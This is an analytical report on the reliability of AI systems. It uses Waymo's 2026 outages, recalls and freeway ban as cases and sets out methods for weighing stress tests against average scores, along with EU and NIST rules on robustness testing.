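Waymo apologised at the hearing and accepted full responsibility for the communication failures. It has made two changes relevant to the backlog. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, so staff can react sooner. Waymo can also mark a region as having a blackout. In Wang (2026), *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, a Waymo director says that cars in a marked region don't need to contact remote staff at dark signals.

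The second change raises coverage, in the terms of selective prediction, because the cars decide more cases themselves. This removes the queue but also the human check. Waymo describes that check as an early precaution, and its cars' record of 7,000 crossings gives some support to dropping it. To judge the trade-off properly, we would want to know how often staff had told a car not to go, but Waymo's filing doesn't give that figure.

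The change also deals with one cause of simultaneous requests. Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* reports that Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, attributed the stoppages to an "operational management failure" in handling many cars at once. In a Reuters analysis carried by the Cyprus Mail, he said that regulators should now demand some proof that robotaxis would cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could also cut the wireless links, in which case adding remote staff would not help.

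Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University and has advised the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules for remote operations, including backup staff for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman both think companies should need further permits once their fleets pass a certain size. The queue example supports this, because simultaneous requests increase with fleet size even if no individual car gets worse. Waymo had just over 2,500 cars at the time of the blackout and more than 4,000 about a year later.

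Waymo answers its critics with its record on ordinary trips. At the hearing, it claimed 88% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths in San Francisco than human drivers would have had. Potter (2026), *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, quotes its national figures of 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries. These are the company's own comparisons, but the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) analyzed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling. Waymo had reported 100 million driverless miles by the end of 2025, which is still too few to show much about deaths.

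That record is consistent with the blackout, because a crash rate doesn't count a car that stops in front of an ambulance without hitting anything. Someone choosing a taxi can reasonably rely on the crash rate, but a fire chief also needs to know how many cars might stop at once.

### The events of November 2026

The construction-zone failures were different because the cars kept going. In April and May 2026, six Waymos in Phoenix and seven near San Francisco drove into freeway construction zones, and Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars. The recall notice, quoted in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, gives two possible reasons. A car may have failed to recognise the zone, or it may have put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. Better detection of unfamiliar inputs might help with the first problem but would do little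 for the second, since a car can recognise a construction zone and still make a bad choice.

Waymo paused its freeway rides, made changes and later resumed them. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every market. The ban lasts until the company shows it has fixed the problems. Waymo says the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

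By November, Waymo had known about the problem with construction zones since the spring and had already tried to correct it, so these zones were hardly unprecedented. They may still be rare in its training data, or each may look different enough from the last to count as out-of-distribution, but outsiders can't check this.

The incident with the patrol vehicles is a better candidate for an unfamiliar input. Police were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind them. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, remembers being confused by his first one, but he slowed down and stayed behind. The car tried to pass, which he takes as a sign that driving software can't always interpret new situations. But traffic breaks are routine in California, so the developers may already have known about them even if the car had never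 encountered one.

On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, described in The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One covers closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy. The other followed a collision at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic. The car obeyed the officer's directions, but something then briefly obstructed the officer. A person directing traffic is familiar, so any unfamiliarity lay in the sequence of events, which a detector that examined each moment separately could easily have missed.

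A federal inquiry into Waymos passing stopped school buses has even less to do with unfamiliar inputs. The buses had their red lights flashing, and most of the violations came after a software update that was supposed to prevent them. Waymo knew about the situation and had written a fix, so the question is whether the fix worked.

*Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes how Waymos stuck in holiday gridlock that July ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours. Traffic jams are familiar inputs, but this one trapped many cars at once, so their batteries ran down together.

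A similar problem occurred in heavy rain on 18 November, when Waymos blocked flooded intersections in San Francisco, apparently because they could not or would not drive through the water (Engadget, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Waymo had recalled nearly 4,000 cars in May after some drove into flooded roads in Texas. Stopping is usually better than driving into a flood, but a car that stops in an intersection still blocks it, and a storm floods many streets at once.

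For the next storm, Waymo instead suspended its Bay Area service at 4 am on 23 November because of the forecast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). In effect, it narrowed the service's operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. Parked cars don't send requests or block ambulances. But passengers couldn't take Waymo rides during the pause, which fell in Thanksgiving week. The method also needs advance warning, which forecasters can give days before a storm but nobody gave before the substation fire.

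## How should stress tests and average scores be weighed before deployment?

The average-case score is enough when errors do little harm and conditions are stable. Otherwise, a buyer should estimate how often each kind of input will occur, how often the system fails on it and how much harm each failure does. Stress tests measure only the failure rates. A buyer who doesn't know the frequencies can compare systems on their worst results, or use a system only in conditions where tests show it works. European law and official US guidance leave most of these choices to developers and buyers.

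### Expected cost

For each condition c, let w(c) be its share of the inputs, e(c) the system's failure rate and k(c) the cost of one failure. The expected cost per input is

expected cost = Σ w(c) × e(c) × k(c)

If every failure does the same harm, the expected harm per input is that harm times the average error rate, so the average score is enough if the benchmark has the same mix of conditions as real use. A program that sorts holiday photographs probably comes close to meeting both requirements. The frequency of each condition doesn't matter if one system has lower expected harm in every condition, because it will then have lower expected harm in any mix.

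Suppose a company is choosing between two programs that read invoices. Program A misreads 1% of ordinary invoices and 40% of unusual ones, such as damaged pages or unfamiliar layouts. Program B misreads 2% and 10%. Let u be the share of unusual invoices, and let an error on one cost K times as much as an error on an ordinary invoice. B is cheaper when

0.30 × K × u > 0.01 × (1 − u)

The left side is what B saves on unusual invoices, and the right side is what its extra errors on ordinary invoices cost. If errors on both kinds cost the same (K = 1), B is cheaper once unusual invoices exceed about 3.2% of the total. If errors on unusual invoices cost ten times as much (K = 10), B is cheaper once they exceed about 0.33%. The table shows the results for 10,000 invoices, of which 100 are unusual.

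| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on ordinary invoices | 99 | 198 |
| Errors on unusual invoices | 40 | 10 |
| Cost if every error costs €1 | €139 | €208 |
| Cost if errors on unusual invoices cost €10 | €499 | €298 |

A has the higher average accuracy, 98.6% against 97.9%, but with the higher cost for unusual invoices it is two thirds more expensive.

The severity of a failure can be harder to estimate than its frequency. Pan and colleagues define risk as the probability of a violation times its average severity. They warn that most failures by AI agents are harmless but a few are catastrophic. A short record of incidents may include none of the catastrophic ones, and the average severity calculated from it will then be far too low.

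### When the frequencies are unknown

The company only needs to know whether the share of unusual invoices is above or below 0.33%. If it checks a random sample of 1,000 recent invoices and finds no unusual ones, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3%, which narrowly favours A. If it finds ten, B is the better choice.

Old invoices are a poor guide if the company is about to expand abroad, and no records exist for unprecedented inputs. One alternative is to compare worst-group accuracy, a system's accuracy on the group of inputs where it does worst, which is 60% for A and 90% for B. A system's average can't fall below its worst-group accuracy, whatever the mix of inputs, so using this method means preparing for the least favourable mix. It favours B even if only one invoice in a million is unusual, although B would then make almost twice as many errors as A.

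Worst-group accuracy also tends to look worse than it is when the groups are small. Suppose a system is 90% accurate on each of 20 groups, and testers try 50 inputs from each. Chance alone will typically bring the lowest of the 20 scores down to about 82%.

A less extreme measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean result over the worst 20% of cases, or whatever share testers choose. If ten equally common conditions have error rates of 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 7, 20 and 30%, the overall mean is 8%, the worst result is 30% and the CVaR at 20% is 25%, the mean of the two highest rates.

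CVaR is useful for a company that has estimated how common each condition is but doesn't fully trust the estimate. The CVaR at 20% is also the highest average error that could occur if no condition became more than five times (1/α) as common as estimated. If the company estimates that 1% of its invoices are unusual and all errors cost the same, A has the lower average error, at 1.39% compared with B's 2.08%. If the true share could be as high as 5%, A's error could reach 2.95% and B's 2.40%, so B is the safer choice.

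Testers can also apply CVaR to the costs of individual tasks. Suppose one agent fails on a tenth of its tasks, at €1 per failure, while another fails once in 10,000 tasks, at €1,000 per failure. Both have an expected cost of 10 cents per task. But over the costliest 1% of tasks, the average is €1 for the first agent and €10 for the second. Princeton University's comment to NIST recommends reporting worst-case outcomes and the distribution of severity for this reason.

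Worst-group accuracy and CVaR both depend on which cases the testers listed. If nobody tested handwritten invoices, neither measure includes failures on them. A developer can also hide low accuracy on one group by merging it with a group that has high accuracy. Conversely, a tester who adds a group of blank pages, each labeled with a "correct" total, will give every program a worst-group accuracy of zero. Some groups are hard to list. In the chest X-ray study, the images on which better models tended to do worse shared no obvious feature. Publishing the list before testing lets other people point out what is missing, though it doesn't solve the problem.

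### Limits on use

Test results can also help an operator set a system's operational design domain, the conditions it is meant for. Pan and colleagues use the broader term "operational envelope", which also covers the intended users, the tools the system relies on, expected changes and likely attacks. They recommend testing typical conditions first, then conditions near the boundaries, where failures become more likely or more severe.

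Suppose an operator requires a car to read at least 95% of road signs correctly. In tests with 1,000 images at each level of fog, the car reads 98% of signs when visibility is 200 metres, 96% at 100 metres and 88% at 50 metres. The 96% has a margin of error of about 1.2 points, so the true figure could be below 95%. The operator therefore sets the minimum visibility at 200 metres. If the car's visibility sensor can read up to 20% too high, the car should stop operating when the sensor reads less than 240 metres. The operator then has to decide how the car will stop safely, and check weather records to estimate how many hours of service it will lose.

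Restricting which inputs a system handles can change which system is better. Suppose a clerk can enter an unusual invoice by hand for €1.50. If the company uses A but sends all 100 unusual invoices to the clerk, the total cost falls from €499 to €249, which is less than B's €298. Doing the same with B would raise the total cost, because B's errors on unusual invoices cost only €1 per invoice on average.

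This works only if the company can recognise unusual invoices. Even without false alarms, A loses its advantage if the company misses more than about a fifth of these invoices. The €1.50 figure also depends on the clerk having time. During the Waymo blackout, requests for help arrived faster than staff could answer them.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, including many that assess job applicants or borrowers, and some medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the main rule on robustness, as adopted in 2024. High-risk systems must have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Backup or fail-safe plans are one way to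 achieve this. Systems must also withstand deliberate attacks, such as poisoned training data and adversarial inputs. In the instructions for use, providers must state a system's accuracy and how they measured it.

The article doesn't set a minimum accuracy or name any stress test, so a supplier could argue that either invoice program is "appropriate". Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. Technical standards are supposed to provide the detail. Authorities presume that a company meets a requirement if it follows a standard that the EU has formally recognised for that requirement.

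The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts. The reasons it gives are late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed, so they will apply even if the standards are late again. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

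CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards bodies, announced exceptional measures to speed up their work. The first recognised standard covers companies' quality management, the subject of Article 17, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). DIN, the German standards body, began its project for a separate robustness standard only on 4 August 2026, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* entry. A company preparing for December 2027 therefore has a legal duty to make its system robust, but no recognised European standard that explains how to test robustness.

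### Guidance in the United States

NIST's guidance is voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026. The draft covers how to choose and run benchmarks for language models and agents, and how to report the results. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every evaluation objective and expects to write guidelines for other kinds of tests. The comment period ended on 31 March 2026, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version.

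NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, still cited AI 800-2 in its July guide. The guide explicitly leaves out the interpretation of results, which a buyer needs when deciding whether to deploy a system.

The Princeton comment recommends that NIST treat reliability as a separate objective alongside capability. Evaluators would then run perturbation tests like the Princeton team's and report the effect of each perturbation. The comment also recommends stating whether a result supports augmentation, in which a person checks the work, or automation, in which nobody does. An agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough for augmentation but not for automation. If a reviewer catches 80% of its errors, uncorrected errors fall from ten to two per 100 tasks, but the reviewer has to check all 100.

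The Princeton researchers also warn in their comment that mistakes in a benchmark's answer key can distort reliability scores more than accuracy scores. An agent that is confident and right will look overconfident if the key is wrong. When they removed tasks with known errors from τ-bench, almost every agent's predictability score improved.

The comment's claim that reliability is independent of capability is less convincing, because more accurate models were usually more reliable on the Princeton team's own dashboard. But the comment's practical requests don't depend on that claim, since two equally accurate agents can still fail in very different ways.

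A second NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), is closer to what a buyer needs. It describes a four-stage method for building a custom assessment (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). An organisation sets its objectives, designs evaluations for its own setting, takes the measurements and then questions the evidence. Because each organisation sets its own objectives, two of them could follow the method correctly and reach opposite decisions about the same system.

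### Training to the test

Once a stress test is public, developers can train their systems on the same perturbations. Training on foggy photographs may make a car drive better in fog, but a good fog score is then weaker evidence of how the car will handle sleet or smoke. For example, training on one kind of image noise did not prepare networks for another kind that looked similar.

One solution is to keep the test private. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) describes a NIST programme that tests volunteers' models on data the developers can't see. Its first three tasks involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety. But outsiders can't check a hidden test for mistakes, such as altered numbers that change the correct answer. Developers can also learn from the scores if they submit many versions of a model, so the organisers need to limit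 submissions.

Testers can also generate new questions for each evaluation, as *GSM-Symbolic* did with its templates. This makes memorised answers useless, but a developer can still train on thousands of questions from the same templates. Keeping an entire kind of perturbation secret is a stronger check, because it tests whether improvements carry over to conditions the developer didn't train for.

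### Better metrics without better reliability

Most training changes in the Stanford project improved only one of the five reliability measures. CSET infers that these changes might also leave unmeasured qualities the same, including performance in real use. A developer could therefore improve every published score without making the system more reliable for its customers.

The inference is plausible, but the project didn't measure performance in real use, so it can't show how often this happens. More encouragingly, developers can fix known weaknesses one at a time if a change improves one measure without harming the others. Starting from a pretrained model raised the combined reliability score by more than 10%, though it slightly reduced accuracy on familiar data.

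CSET concludes that a single test procedure for reliability would be a mistake and that requirements should depend on the use. This is a stronger argument against a universal robustness score than against stress tests. A company that processes invoices needs to know how its program handles torn pages, poor scans and new layouts, and it can test those directly. It doesn't need evidence that the program is reliable in general.

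### Testing costs and monitoring after release

Stress tests can be expensive. Testing ten perturbations at five levels each takes 50 times as many runs as the original benchmark, not counting combinations of perturbations or repeated runs. Predicting some results from others can reduce the number of runs, but a small company may still be unable to afford them.

A test is worth paying for if it could change a decision with enough money or harm at stake. In the invoice example, when errors on unusual invoices cost €10 each, choosing A instead of B costs an extra €201 per 10,000 invoices, or about €20,100 a year for a company that processes a million. If that company would otherwise choose A, a €5,000 stress test can be expected to pay for itself within a year as long as the chance that it correctly leads to a switch to B is above about 25%. A company with only 10,000 invoices a year would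 do better to rely on the average score and correct mistakes as they appear.

Monitoring after release can reveal conditions that testers left out and show when frequencies have changed, such as when unusual invoices pass 0.33% of the total. But it finds failures only after they have happened, so it is a poor substitute for testing if a single failure could kill someone. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in a NIST report, say that demand for monitoring is growing but that best practices, validated methods and common terms are still at an early stage. The EU has dropped its plan for a compulsory template for monitoring plans, and the European Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary one by 2 September 2027.

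Even simple monitoring data can mislead. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 cases in which self-driving test cars from four companies left autonomous mode on Californian roads between December 2017 and November 2019. The companies ranked differently by total cases than by cases per mile. Waymo's rate seemed to fall by about 2% a month, but its monthly counts varied about twice as much as a simple random model predicts. After allowing for this extra variation, the researchers could no longer distinguish the fall from chance.
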